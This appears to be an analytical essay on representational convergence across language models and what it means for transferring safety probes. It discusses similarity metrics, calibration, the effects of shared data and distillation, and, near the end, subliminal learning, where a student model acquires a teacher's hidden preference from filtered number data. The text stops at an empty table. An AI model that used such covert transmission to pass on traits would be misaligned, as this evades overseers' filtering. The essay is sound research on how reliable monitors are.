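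The basic argument is short. A language model computes a vector f(x) for a text x, and it has a vector g(y) for every token y that could come next. The inner product f(x) · g(y) is the token's score, or *logit*, and the model turns the logits into probabilities. The ratio between the probabilities of two tokens depends only on the difference between their logits:

log [p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x)] = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀))

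If two models give the same probabilities, the right-hand side is the same for both, whatever x and y are. Each choice of y gives one linear equation connecting the two models' vectors for x. If the vectors have M coordinates, M independent equations are enough to calculate one model's vector from the other's. The calculation is the same for every text, so a single linear map connects the two representations.

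This argument requires the token vectors to vary in every direction, which theorists call *diversity*. A language model usually has many more tokens than coordinates, so it can easily meet this condition. The two models must also have the same set of tokens and the same number of coordinates in their vectors, although their architectures may differ.

Real models never have exactly the same probabilities. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that even when two models' probabilities are as close as we like, their representations can remain far from any linear match. The paper measures closeness by *KL divergence*, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Training a language model amounts to reducing the KL divergence between its predictions and its data.

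For example, suppose two image classifiers both assign a picture of a truck a 99.9% probability of being "truck". The first assigns 0.09% to "automobile" and 0.01% to "frog", and the second does the reverse. The KL divergence between their outputs is only about 0.002, because they differ only in how they split the remaining 0.1%. But the ratio of "automobile" to "frog" is 9 in the first model and 1/9 in the second, so the two models may place trucks near very different things.

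Nielsen and colleagues' proof uses the same idea. They take a model, shuffle the positions of its labels, and make the label vectors longer so that both versions become more confident. In one simulation, increasing their length from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when two representations are identical up to a linear map, never rose above 0.001.

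They found something similar in models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained the same network twice and limited its final representation to two dimensions. The two models performed almost equally well, with test losses of 1.19 and 1.18. In one model, the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, but in the other, between the automobiles and the horses. The mean canonical correlation was 0.55.

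If the classes form a ring, a straight line can separate a group of them from the rest only if they are neighbours. A linear probe could then separate trucks and ships from the other classes in the first model but not in the second. Even replication, the weakest form of invariance, would fail, although the two models are equally good at their task.

The example is less informative about large language models, because two dimensions leave very little room for ten classes and a language model has thousands of dimensions. The KL divergence between the two classifiers was also about 1.1, so their predictions differed even though their losses were similar. In a separate experiment with synthetic data, Nielsen and colleagues found that wider networks learned more similar representations, as the capacity argument predicts.

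Their sequel, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), gives a more hopeful result. If two models' logits are close, their final representations must be close to linearly related. A small KL divergence can guarantee this too, but only if neither model gives any token a very low probability. With 50,000 tokens, at least one must have a probability of 1/50,000 or less. Even if none falls below that, the bound on the squared distance between the logits is about 23 million times the KL divergence, which is too loose to be useful.

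The sequel also tested *distillation*, in which developers train a student model to copy a teacher. Students trained by minimising KL divergence, the usual method, could match the teacher's predictions and still lose concepts that a linear probe could find in the teacher. Students that copied the logits kept more of these concepts. A developer who distils a monitored model in the usual way therefore cannot assume that the student has the safety signal just because it behaves like its teacher. But these results cover only the last layer, and many safety probes use earlier layers.

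### Reality or a record of it

*Reality and Practice*, a 2026 philosophical reply to Huh and colleagues, accepts that models are converging but denies that the mathematics shows they are converging on reality. The derivation ends in a table of how often things occur together in whatever source produced the data. Even a perfect fit would be a fit to the data, and the derivation doesn't require the table to depict an ideal object behind the data. Drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy, the paper proposes instead that categories are useful ways of compressing experience, and that words and images match because people use them together. On this view, the geometry that models share reflects current human practice and will change when that practice does.

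Huh and colleagues allow a reading like this, since they write that an "event" may be any variable that indexes observations, with no further physical meaning. But convergence can show less under this reading. If the source is a record of what people write, models that fit it perfectly will converge on people's errors too.

Ramidi and Scharp reach a similar conclusion from the meanings of words. "Dragon" is close to "serpent" and "monster" in English, and the same is true of their Portuguese translations. Images of dragons also resemble images of serpents. Dragons don't exist, so they can't have produced these similarities. Ramidi and Scharp therefore think that the shared structure reflects the world as people experience it and represent it to one another, including in fiction.

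Measures of similarity also cannot settle what a representation is about, as Landau and Keren (2026) point out in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. They apply a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about minds. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever someone sees a dog, and also when they see a horse in poor light. We would like to say that the state means "dog" and that the person is mistaken about the horse. But if a state means whatever causes it, then this one means "dog, or horse in poor light", and the person has made no mistake. A second person with the same brain states would agree with the first about every animal, whichever meaning is right, so comparing the two people would not show what the state means.

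A harmfulness probe has the same problem. It may give high scores to both harmful requests and crime novels. One team could say that the probe detects harm but makes mistakes about fiction, and another that it accurately detects violent language. If a probe on a second model gives high scores to the same texts, both descriptions still fit just as well.

Landau and Keren suggest looking at what a representation does. On one influential theory, a state's meaning depends on its function, which a system can acquire through learning as well as through evolution. We would then need to know which later parts of the model use the representation, and what that use achieves. Comparing the geometry of two models' representations does not show this.

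### Harm and honesty

The strongest evidence that models converge because they describe the same world comes from physical properties such as a galaxy's mass or a molecule's energy. Harmfulness depends partly on facts of this kind. Chemistry determines whether two cleaning products give off a poisonous gas when mixed, so we should expect good models to agree about it. But whether a question about the gas is harmful also depends on who is asking, what they intend and what the rules allow. A nurse and a poisoner may type the same words, and if the text does not reveal the difference, no encoder can recover it. Models that agree perfectly will then all be wrong about the same person.

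A similar distinction applies to honesty. Whether a city is in a particular country is a fact about the world, so the shared-world view gives some reason to expect different models to separate true statements from false ones. But an honest speaker can be wrong, and deception depends on what the speaker believes. A language model's beliefs, if it has any, are inside that model, so a shared external world gives no direct reason to expect two models to represent their own deception in the same way. Both might learn about lying from human stories and apply what they learned to themselves, but that assumption needs its own evidence.

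A defender of the hypothesis can reply that human judgements are part of the world too. Descriptions of murder occur near descriptions of arrest, grief and condemnation, and a model that learns these patterns will learn a good deal about what people consider harmful. Language models have similarly learned from text an arrangement of colours that matches human perception.

This reply makes convergence on harm depend on the source of the data. Models that learned from one society's writings should converge on that society's judgements, and models trained only on galaxies or molecules should have no such judgements. It also becomes hard to tell whether models converge because they describe the same world or because their training sets overlap, since the same documents supply both the facts and the attitudes. Ramidi and Scharp note that many philosophers doubt that moral words describe the world,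 and that many who think they do regard the things described as less than fundamental. A company running a monitor need not settle that debate, but it needs the signal to follow its own policy, which may differ from the average judgement in the training data.

Convergence may also be weakest for rare harmful concepts, where a safety monitor most depends on it. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) propose that models share a record of which attributes each object has, such as that a lemon is yellow and sour. Each object has only a few of the many possible attributes, and models represent these roughly as directions that add together. On this account, models learn less precisely about things they see less often. They tested this on common English words and found that language models and text encoders agreed more about the more frequent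 ones. They did not test harmful concepts, but the same pattern would mean less agreement about an obscure poison than about a gun.

Astronomers could compare the models with redshifts and stellar masses estimated independently of those models. Harmfulness has no equivalent measurement. Researchers test a harmfulness probe against labels from people or from language models trained on human writing. If the labels and the encoders both reflect the same society's attitudes, a high AUROC on every encoder cannot show whether the signal tracks harm itself or only what that society calls harmful.

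## The view that the agreement comes from the measure and the architecture

The case for a shared world rests largely on similarity scores, which can be high for other reasons. Some formulas give substantial scores even to unrelated representations, especially when the vectors have many dimensions and the sample is small. Nearly all current language models are also transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to combine information from different tokens, so they may process text in similar ways even before training. To the extent that the formula or the shared architecture explains why two models agree, their agreement is not evidence about whether they have learned what is harmful.

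### Two ways to score similarity

Suppose two models turn the same n texts into vectors. We stack the vectors into tables X and Y, with one row per text, and subtract each column's average. *Centred kernel alignment* (CKA), in its usual linear form, is then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. XᵀY records how strongly each coordinate of one model varies with each coordinate of the other, and the denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. We get the same number if each model lists the inner products of all pairs of texts and we take the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Rotation preserves inner products, so encoders A and B from the toy example have a CKA of 1. Encoder C, with its stretched verb axis, has a CKA of only 0.39 with A.

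*Mutual k-nearest neighbours* compares the k texts closest to each text i in the first model, N_X(i), with the k closest in the second, N_Y(i):

mKNN(X, Y) = average over i of |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

This measure depends on which texts are closest but not on how close they are. Encoders A and C scored zero on it with k = 1.

### What unrelated models score

Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić worked out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* what each measure gives when two representations have nothing to do with each other. For CKA they took a simple case in which X has d_x coordinates and Y has d_y, all uncorrelated and with a variance of 1. The true covariance between any coordinate of X and any coordinate of Y is zero, but a finite sample almost never gives exactly zero. With n texts, the expected square of each estimated covariance is 1/(n − 1). There are d_x × d_y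 of these covariances, so the expected sum of their squares, the *interaction energy*, is

d_x d_y / (n − 1)

Doubling the width of both models quadruples the numerator of CKA for unrelated representations. The denominator grows too, but more slowly at first. If both models have width d and are compared on n inputs, the denominator is about d + d²/(n − 1), so the CKA of unrelated representations is roughly d/(n − 1 + d).

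Width does not affect the neighbour measure in this way. Each text has n − 1 possible neighbours, so each of its k nearest in one model has a k/(n − 1) chance of also being among its k nearest in an unrelated model.

| Texts | Width of both models | CKA by chance | Shared neighbours by chance (k = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 512 | 0.33 | 0.0098 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.0098 |
| 1,024 | 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.0098 |
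| 10,000 | 4,096 | 0.29 | 0.0010 |

Real representations vary more along some directions than others, which makes their chance CKA lower than in the table. But width also inflates CKA when two models' representations are related. Gröger and colleagues prove that in a simple model of this case, CKA approaches 1 as the vectors get wider and the number of texts stays fixed, however weak the real relationship is.

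Depth causes a second distortion. Researchers rarely know which layers to compare, so they often try every pair and report the best score. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 pairs of layers, and the highest of 1,024 chance scores will be well above the average. In a simulation with unrelated representations, the best CKA was higher for 128-layer models than for two-layer models.

Safety probes have the same problem. Suppose a team uses 50 harmful and 50 harmless texts to test probes that detect nothing. Their AUROC will vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.06. If the team tries 32 layers and the layers' results are independent, the best layer will score about 0.62 on average. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the real inflation is smaller, but it will recur in every model the team searches in this way.

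### Shuffling the texts

Instead of relying on a formula for chance, Gröger and colleagues measure it. They shuffle the rows of one model's table, so that its vector for one text is paired with the other model's vector for a different text. This leaves each model's own arrangement intact but destroys any correspondence between the two. They compute the score again, repeat the shuffle many times (200 in their simulations), and find the threshold τ that about 5% of the scores exceed. An observed score s then becomes

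calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. A CKA of 0.85 sounds high, but if the threshold is 0.80, the calibrated score is only 0.25. When s is the best score from many pairs of layers, they apply each shuffle to all the layers and take the best score again, so the threshold allows for the search.

Gröger and colleagues used this test to repeat the comparison behind the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, on 204 pairs of language and vision models and 1,024 captioned images. Calibration lowered CKA's correlation with the language models' capability ranking from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that emphasises short distances showed no alignment after calibration. The models' representations therefore matched in which items were near one another, but not in how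 near they were or in the overall layout. Gröger and colleagues call this narrower kind of convergence the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*.

### From a thousand items to millions

In a small sample, two models may have the same nearest neighbour for an item because the sample contains no closer match. Among 1,024 images, the nearest match to a particular Volvo may be another make of car. Among a million, the two models may reasonably differ, with a vision model matching the Volvo to a car photographed from the same angle and a language model matching it to a caption about the same type of Volvo.

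In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues tested this by keeping the same 1,024 queries and enlarging the pool of possible neighbours to 15 million. Agreement between text and images fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for the ten nearest neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 for the single nearest. The score expected by chance fell even faster, so 0.008 is still about 12,000 times chance. But most of the matches they found in the largest pools were near-duplicates that their filters had missed.

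Agreement on the neighbour measure does not always fall sharply as the pool grows. Two OpenLLaMA language models of different sizes agreed on the single nearest neighbour 59% to 62% of the time across pool sizes up to a million, and two DINOv2 vision models agreed 35% to 45% of the time. Both comparisons were within one model family, so they do not show whether agreement between a Llama and a Qwen model would be as stable.

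Koepke and colleagues conclude from a test with labelled photographs that text and image models share broad categories but arrange the items within each category differently. When each class had 49 photographs to choose from, an item's nearest neighbour belonged to the right class 46% of the time in the vision model and 58% of the time in the language model, which worked from detailed captions. The nearest neighbour was the same item in both models only about 11% of the time. The researchers also tested 55 language models and found that recent ones did not continue the earlier trend of stronger models matching vision more closely.

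Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that enlarging the pool makes the test depend on much finer distinctions, because ten neighbours are about 1% of a pool of 1,024 but a tiny fraction of 15 million. When they increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the pool, agreement was nearly stable. Koepke and colleagues had also found this, and took it as evidence that the agreement is coarse.

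Shi and colleagues also measured how quickly agreement on ten neighbours falls as the sample grows, for different pairs of models. Each doubling of the sample reduced agreement by about a third between vision and language models, by about 14% between two vision models, and by less than 1% between copies of one language model trained from different random starting points. Models that have more in common agree on finer distinctions. Safety monitors often need such distinctions, for example between a question about gutting a fish and one about gutting a human. Two models could both place these questions near others about cutting up bodies, yet differ on which is closer to a question about murder.

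### Agreement before training

The shuffling test breaks the link between each text and its vector, so it can rule out similarity that would appear whatever the texts were. But two models may represent the same text similarly only because they are built alike, and that similarity would pass the test.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 language models with randomly initialised versions to see how much similarity exists before training. On 800 reasoning problems, the average CKA between models was 0.864 for the untrained versions and 0.612 for the trained ones. Both figures are probably inflated, because 800 problems is few for vectors with thousands of coordinates. But the result is not just an artefact of CKA, since the neighbour measure was also higher for untrained models (0.592) than for trained ones (0.435), and chance would give less than 0.01.

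An untrained transformer can preserve much information about its input. It spreads its attention fairly evenly over the tokens, so its vector for a text is roughly a scrambled average of the words. Texts that share many words will get similar vectors in any such network. Usama and Chang's problems also came from four benchmarks with different formats, which would make them easy to group by format alone.

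Usama and Chang infer that training makes models less similar, and that the remaining similarity comes from shared architecture and shared language statistics. The first inference follows from their scores, but the second does not. Training may replace similarity based on words with similarity based on meaning, so the total can fall while the learned part grows. Subtracting the untrained score from the trained one would therefore not show how much the models had learned in common. Similar starting points also cannot easily explain why image models and caption models agree, since a photograph and its caption share no words or pixels. Nor can they easily explain the earlier match between models of galaxy images and models of spectra.

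Usama and Chang then looked at where in the network trained models agree. They divided each model at the first layer where a probe could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models take in a problem in similar ways but produce their answers differently. But they also report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with that drop.

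The models were also more alike on problems they tended to get wrong. CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on those that at least ten solved. Pairs of models had a higher CKA on problems where their answers differed (0.951) than where they gave the same answer (0.906). Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed must work similarly, whereas on other hard problems attention becomes diffuse and the models' differences become less distinct. Attention was more diffuse on problems that fewer models solved, but this is only a correlation.

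Finally, they looked for a shared signal of correctness. Probes trained on one model predicted whether another would answer correctly 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the signal from a model changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of its answers. The similarity between representations therefore did not show that the models reasoned alike or used what their representations had in common.

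A safety team can make the same comparison with an untrained model. If a probe on a randomly initialised model separates harmful from harmless prompts nearly as well as a probe on the trained one, the words in the prompts may be enough to explain the result, and finding the signal in more transformers would not rule that out.

### Architecture in vision models

Vision research offers a better test of architecture because researchers still use two very different designs. Convolutional networks scan an image with small filters, while vision transformers divide it into patches and use attention to relate them. In *The Triangle of Similarity*, Sirikova and Chan (2026) compared models of both kinds on 5,000 small photographs. The transformers formed a tight group by CKA, even though some had learned from class labels, some from captions and one from images alone. The convolutional networks formed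 a looser group, and similarity between the groups was consistently lower.

The same division appeared with Procrustes similarity, which measures how closely one set of vectors fits another after rotation. But the sample was small and included only two convolutional designs. The transformers were also not all independent, since LLaVA's image encoder comes from CLIP, which was in the comparison too. Still, the result shows that architecture can matter a good deal even when training methods differ. A team that finds a safety signal in Llama, Qwen and Mistral has changed the developer and some of the data but kept the basic architecture.

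### Is convergence only local?

Two groups have challenged the claim that models converge only in their local neighbourhoods. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, point out that the earlier comparison changed two things at once. The neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two, they built a global measure that ignores exact distances. It links each model's items in a *minimum spanning tree*, the network with the smallest total length that connects them all, and counts how many links two models' trees share.

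All 204 pairs of models shared more links than expected by chance, even after calibration, and more capable models generally shared more. You et al. then gave less weight to shared links whose lengths differed. When a 1% difference in length cut a link's weight to 37%, both the local and the global scores fell to about 6% of their original values. The lower scores partly reflect the stricter rule, but the tendency for scores to rise with capability also weakened. They conclude that models converge on which items are related, at both scales, and much less on the distances between them.

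Shi and colleagues think the spanning tree reflects less global structure than it seems to. Every tree includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the shared links in the model pairs they studied. The tree measure therefore mostly repeats the neighbour measure with k = 1. The other shared links were more common than expected by chance, but they did not clearly increase with model size.

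They object mainly to calibrating the best score from many layers. CKA's chance score differs between layers because it depends on how many directions a layer's representations effectively use. The layer with the highest chance score therefore tends to set the threshold for the best score, even though the models may agree most at a different layer.

Suppose a small model's best CKA with a vision model is 0.50 and the threshold is 0.20. Its calibrated score is 0.30/0.80, or 0.38. A larger model has a best CKA of 0.60, at a layer where chance would also give 0.20, so agreement at that layer has improved. But another of its layers has a chance score of 0.45, which raises the threshold for the whole search to 0.45. The larger model's calibrated score is therefore 0.15/0.55, or 0.27, and it appears to agree less with the vision model than the small one does.

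Something like this happened in real models. Shi and colleagues measured the rank correlation between language-model size and the best CKA in four model families.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend persisted only in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold. But when the layer was chosen in advance, either halfway through the network or at the end, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its direction in all four families. The paper concludes that global convergence remains an open question.

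This is a good objection to comparing calibrated scores between models of different sizes, but the shuffling test still limits how often unrelated models appear related. The evidence for global convergence is also weak. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA each had only three sizes, too few for a statistically significant trend. On LLaMA-1, calibrating each pair of layers before choosing the best also reversed the trend, a reversal Shi and colleagues had not predicted. Normalising the vectors differently changed the BLOOMZ correlation at the middle layer from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for shared neighbours. So even the neighbour trend, which both sides accept, can depend on a routine choice in preparing the data.

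### One direction among many

Even a perfectly calibrated score would describe the whole representation, and a safety signal may be only a small part of it. CKA adds up squared covariances, so a direction counts in proportion to the square of its variance. Suppose a model's representations vary along eleven uncorrelated directions. Ten are unrelated to harm and carry 9.9% of the variance each, while the safety direction carries 1%. The squares of the first ten add up to 0.09801, and the safety direction adds 0.0001, about 0.1% of the total.

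If a second model has the same ten directions but no safety direction, the CKA between the two is √(0.09801/0.09811), or 0.9995. Yet a probe could have an AUROC of 1 on the first model and 0.5, no better than chance, on the second. If the two models instead share only the safety direction, their CKA is about 0.001, although a probe could work perfectly on both. The neighbour measure has a similar weakness, because a direction with so little variance rarely affects which texts are closest.

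The safety direction's share of the variance also depends on the texts, and may be tiny on Wikipedia captions but much larger on a set that is half harmful requests. If the direction had half the variance and the other ten directions had 5% each, it would account for 91% of the sum of the squared shares, and two models could not have a high CKA without sharing it. But the harmful and harmless texts in such a set may also differ in length, topic or source, and the score would rise just as much if the models shared a direction for one of those instead.

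A similarity score above its shuffled baseline is therefore evidence that two models arrange a particular set of texts in related ways. It provides almost no information about a safety direction unless that direction accounts for much of the variation in the models' representations of those texts. A more direct check is to fit a probe on each model and compare the probes' scores on new texts, separately for harmful and harmless texts. If the probes rank the texts within each class similarly, they agree on more than their training labels.

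## The view that the agreement comes from shared training data

Two probes may rank harmful texts in the same order because both models learned from the same documents. Suppose nearly everything on the web about a solvent is news of poisonings. Models that learn from the web will tend to associate the solvent with harm, and probes on all of them may overrate the harm in a chemist's routine question about it. Shuffling the texts or testing untrained models would not expose the problem, because the models did learn the association.

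If shared training data contributes to the agreement, models should agree on mistakes as well as on facts. The shared-world view can explain why two models both place Lyon in France, but it less easily explains why both would make the same mistake.

### How model families come to share data

The GPT, Jamba, Llama, PaLM and Phi models come from five companies, but their training data overlap because their developers all collected text from the web. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, point out that all five model families learned from parts of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. GPT, Llama and PaLM also have Wikipedia and collections of books in common.

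Model families can also share the smaller sets of example answers that developers use for fine-tuning. Tsatsos, for example, studied Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the same samples. Models usually learn which requests to refuse during fine-tuning, so a shared set of answers may affect a harmfulness signal more than its size suggests.

DeepSeek's larger models wrote most of those samples, so training on them was also distillation. Companies routinely distil their own models. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) gave the example of Google's Gemini Flash models, which learn from larger Gemini models. When the teacher belongs to another company, the two model families are no longer independent. Reuters reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and described several such cases in *China taps US AI models to train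 homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on 10,750 examples they had built from answers by OpenAI's o1. Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models.

Distillation is now the subject of a diplomatic dispute. In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. One puzzling detail is that the agencies list GPT-5 among the teachers of DeepSeek's R1 and V3, which were first released months before GPT-5. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*, that China's Ministry of Commerce called the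 accusations groundless and said distillation is a common practice that US companies also use.

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a developer of the open model Olmo 3 responds to an earlier accusation by Anthropic. The developer estimates that Moonshot and another company, MiniMax, may have obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude, far more than the 20 billion in an Olmo 3 fine-tuning set, but doubts that this was crucial to the companies' success. The developer also describes training on model-generated text as everyday practice, including for Olmo 3. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, similarly says that Zyphra distils too, and that such data mostly prepares a model for reinforcement learning, which produces the larger gains in ability.

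Distillation can make models less independent without making them much more capable. Training a student model on a few thousand of a teacher's answers about drugs or weapons may not improve its mathematics at all, but may still determine which requests it treats as harmful. If two open-weight families both learned this from Claude, finding the same harmfulness signal in both does not give a researcher two fully independent results, because both signals partly reflect what Claude treats as harmful.

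### Training with more or less in common

Li and colleagues tested whether sharing training data makes models more alike. They built pairs of training sets, varying the share of identical examples from none to all, and trained one model on each set. They kept the task, the architecture and the size of the training sets the same. The models were image classifiers, a small image generator, and small language models trained on Shakespeare or simple children's stories. For each training collection, the team used ten random seeds for the image models and six for the language models, and compared the two models in each pair by CKA.

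CKA rose steadily with overlap in nearly every case, with the image generator a partial exception. It also rose on test data unlike anything in training, such as photographs of house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles. Chance similarity cannot easily explain this trend, because the width of the vectors and the test data were the same at every level of overlap.

Li and colleagues next varied how much the two models' tasks overlapped. In one version, the training sets shared some image classes or bodies of text. CKA usually rose with the number shared, but so did the number of shared examples. To keep the examples fixed, they made a set of images that each combine a shape, a digit and a colour, trained both classifiers on the same images, and changed only the labels. At the lowest overlap, one classifier learned to name the shape and the other the digit. At the middle level,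 each learned two attributes, one of them shared. At the highest, both learned all three. CKA again rose with the overlap.

Models trained on identical examples can still differ if they learned to do different things with them. Language model developers share training objectives as well as data. Nearly all train their models to predict the next token and then to answer helpfully and refuse harmful requests. These shared objectives might make the models' harmfulness signals more alike even if every company wrote its fine-tuning set from scratch.

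These experiments don't clearly show whether data or task matters more. Li and colleagues calculated the mutual information between overlap and CKA, which was 0.360 for data, 0.566 for task and 0.747 when both varied together. But mutual information measures how predictably CKA follows overlap, not how much CKA rises, and the task figure comes from one kind of classifier on one set of images. The models were also small, and each pair had only one architecture. A language model trained only on Shakespeare would not have learned what a phishing email is, so the experiments support a general mechanism but don't show how strongly it affects safety signals in large models.

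### Samples with no document in common

Even at the lowest setting in these experiments, where two training sets had no examples in common, the data were related because both sets came from the same collection. Li and colleagues themselves cite earlier work on images such as faces, in which models trained on entirely separate samples had similar representations.

The same should be true of text. Suppose we train one model on the even-numbered pages of a web crawl and another on the odd-numbered pages. In both halves, people write very differently about gutting a fish and gutting a human, so the two models can agree without training on any of the same documents.

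This is a good objection to the view that models agree because they were trained on the same documents, but not to the broader view that they agree because they were trained on samples of what the same population writes. On the broader view, removing every duplicate between two corpora would not make the models independent. If news of poisonings dominates the web's coverage of the solvent, it will dominate that coverage in both halves of the crawl.

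The broader version is close to the shared-world view, since people's writing is partly about the world, but the two lead to different predictions. A language model trained only on nineteenth-century books should associate arsenic with death as strongly as any modern model does, because arsenic was just as poisonous then. But it might treat a request for laudanum as ordinary, because pharmacists sold this opium solution freely for much of that century. A probe that scores requests for either substance as harmful on modern models could give the same result on this model for arsenic but not for laudanum.

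### Shared mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models make the same mistake. They used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, Hugging Face's (349 models and 12,032 questions) and Stanford's Helm (71 models and 14,042 questions). When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average on Hugging Face and 60% on Helm. Picking among the wrong answers at random would have produced a match about 13% and 33% of the time. The Hugging Face questions mostly had ten options and the Helm questions four, which helps explain why both Helm figures are higher.

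Random choice is a weak baseline. People who write multiple-choice questions try to make some wrong answers tempting, so even unrelated models may choose the same one. Comparing how often different pairs of models agree is more informative. On Hugging Face, after controlling for other characteristics, models from the same company matched 6.6 percentage points more often, and models with the same base architecture matched 7.6 points more often.

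On Helm, agreement between models depended much more on their accuracy than on whether they came from the same company. Kim and colleagues estimate that two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average will match about 13.5 points more often than two average ones, while coming from the same company adds only 2.2 points. One possible explanation is that developers of the better models used more of the same data. Another is that good models answer the easy questions correctly, so the questions that two good models both miss may be the ones with an especially plausible wrong answer. A third is that the answer key may be wrong on some questions, in which case two models that both give the right answer count as making the same mistake. The Helm regression included only company and accuracy, not training data, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

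Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that connects the two models. Whatever the reason for the match, it would be a serious mistake to treat them as independent just because different companies sell them.

Shared mistakes can also affect the labels used to test a probe. Kim and colleagues graded models against another model's answers and found that this inflated the scores of models less accurate than the grader, because wrong answers that matched the grader's own were marked correct. Researchers run the same risk when they use a language model to label test examples as harmful or harmless. If the labelling model and the probed model are both wrong about the solvent, their shared mistake will raise the probe's AUROC.

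Forecasts of real events seem to show even stronger dependence. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three now-old models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions that had since been settled. The models' errors had pairwise correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. By the formula for the effective number of raters, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

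However, forecasters' errors correlate even when they share no sources, because they all face the same outcomes. Two people who answer 50% to every question will have perfectly correlated errors, since each outcome puts them off by the same amount in the same direction. But unpredictable outcomes don't explain all of the models' error. A crowd of human forecasters had an average squared error of 0.084, against 0.161 to 0.183 for the models, and all three models overestimated the chance of a "yes" on average. Spiro suggests overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning and similar architecture as possible causes, but does not try to separate them.

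Newer models may be more alike than older ones. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, asked 18 models to rank the sentences of 120 web documents by importance, and compared the top fifth of each ranking. After they subtracted the overlap expected from sentence position and length, the remaining overlap was 5.6% of the chosen sentences for two models from 2024, 17.8% for two from 2026, and 4.0% for two human readers who had highlighted passages for their own purposes. Importance has no correct answer, so the models' remaining agreement is not a shared mistake, but a fact about the world cannot easily explain it either.

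Nakayashiki and Watanabe call the rise suggestive. Four of their five models from 2024 had open weights and none was a leading model of its time, while five of the six from 2026 were closed and three were leading models. They also found that models from different countries agreed as much as models from the same country, and they treat this as evidence against shared data as the cause. That follows only if companies in different countries trained on different text, and web crawls and distillation are both reasons to doubt that they did.

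### A preference carried by numbers

Distillation can also be used to test what two models must have in common before a trait can pass between them. In *subliminal learning*, a student model acquires a preference from a teacher through data that does not mention that preference. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect. They told a teacher model to love owls, had it generate sequences of numbers, filtered out anything that referred to owls, and fine-tuned a student on what was left. The student also developed a preference for owls. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) recount in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that the effect did not appear when the teacher and student came from different base models.

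A shared starting point could explain this result. In simplified form, suppose that both models begin with the weights θ and that fine-tuning moves the teacher a small distance to θ + Δ. On any input, the teacher's output will differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a table of how much each output changes with each weight. If the student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce half the squared difference, its weights change by

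step = ηJᵀJΔ

The inner product of this step with Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which cannot be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the input is about. A student that starts from other weights has a different J, so its step has no guaranteed relation to Δ.

If shared initial weights fully explained subliminal learning, it could not make one model family depend on another, because separate families do not share their initial weights. Tang and colleagues tested this explanation by varying what the teacher and student had in common. They used Pythia models with 160 million parameters and OLMo models with one billion, because both come in versions that differ in initial weights, training data order or corpus. Some public Pythia versions had the same initial weights despite their labels, so the researchers trained two new ones.

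They compared students with controls trained on numbers from an unmodified model. A student counted as a success if it gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control did. The last column gives the median gain of the successful students over their matched controls.

| Teacher and student | Successful students | Median gain of the successful ones (percentage points) |
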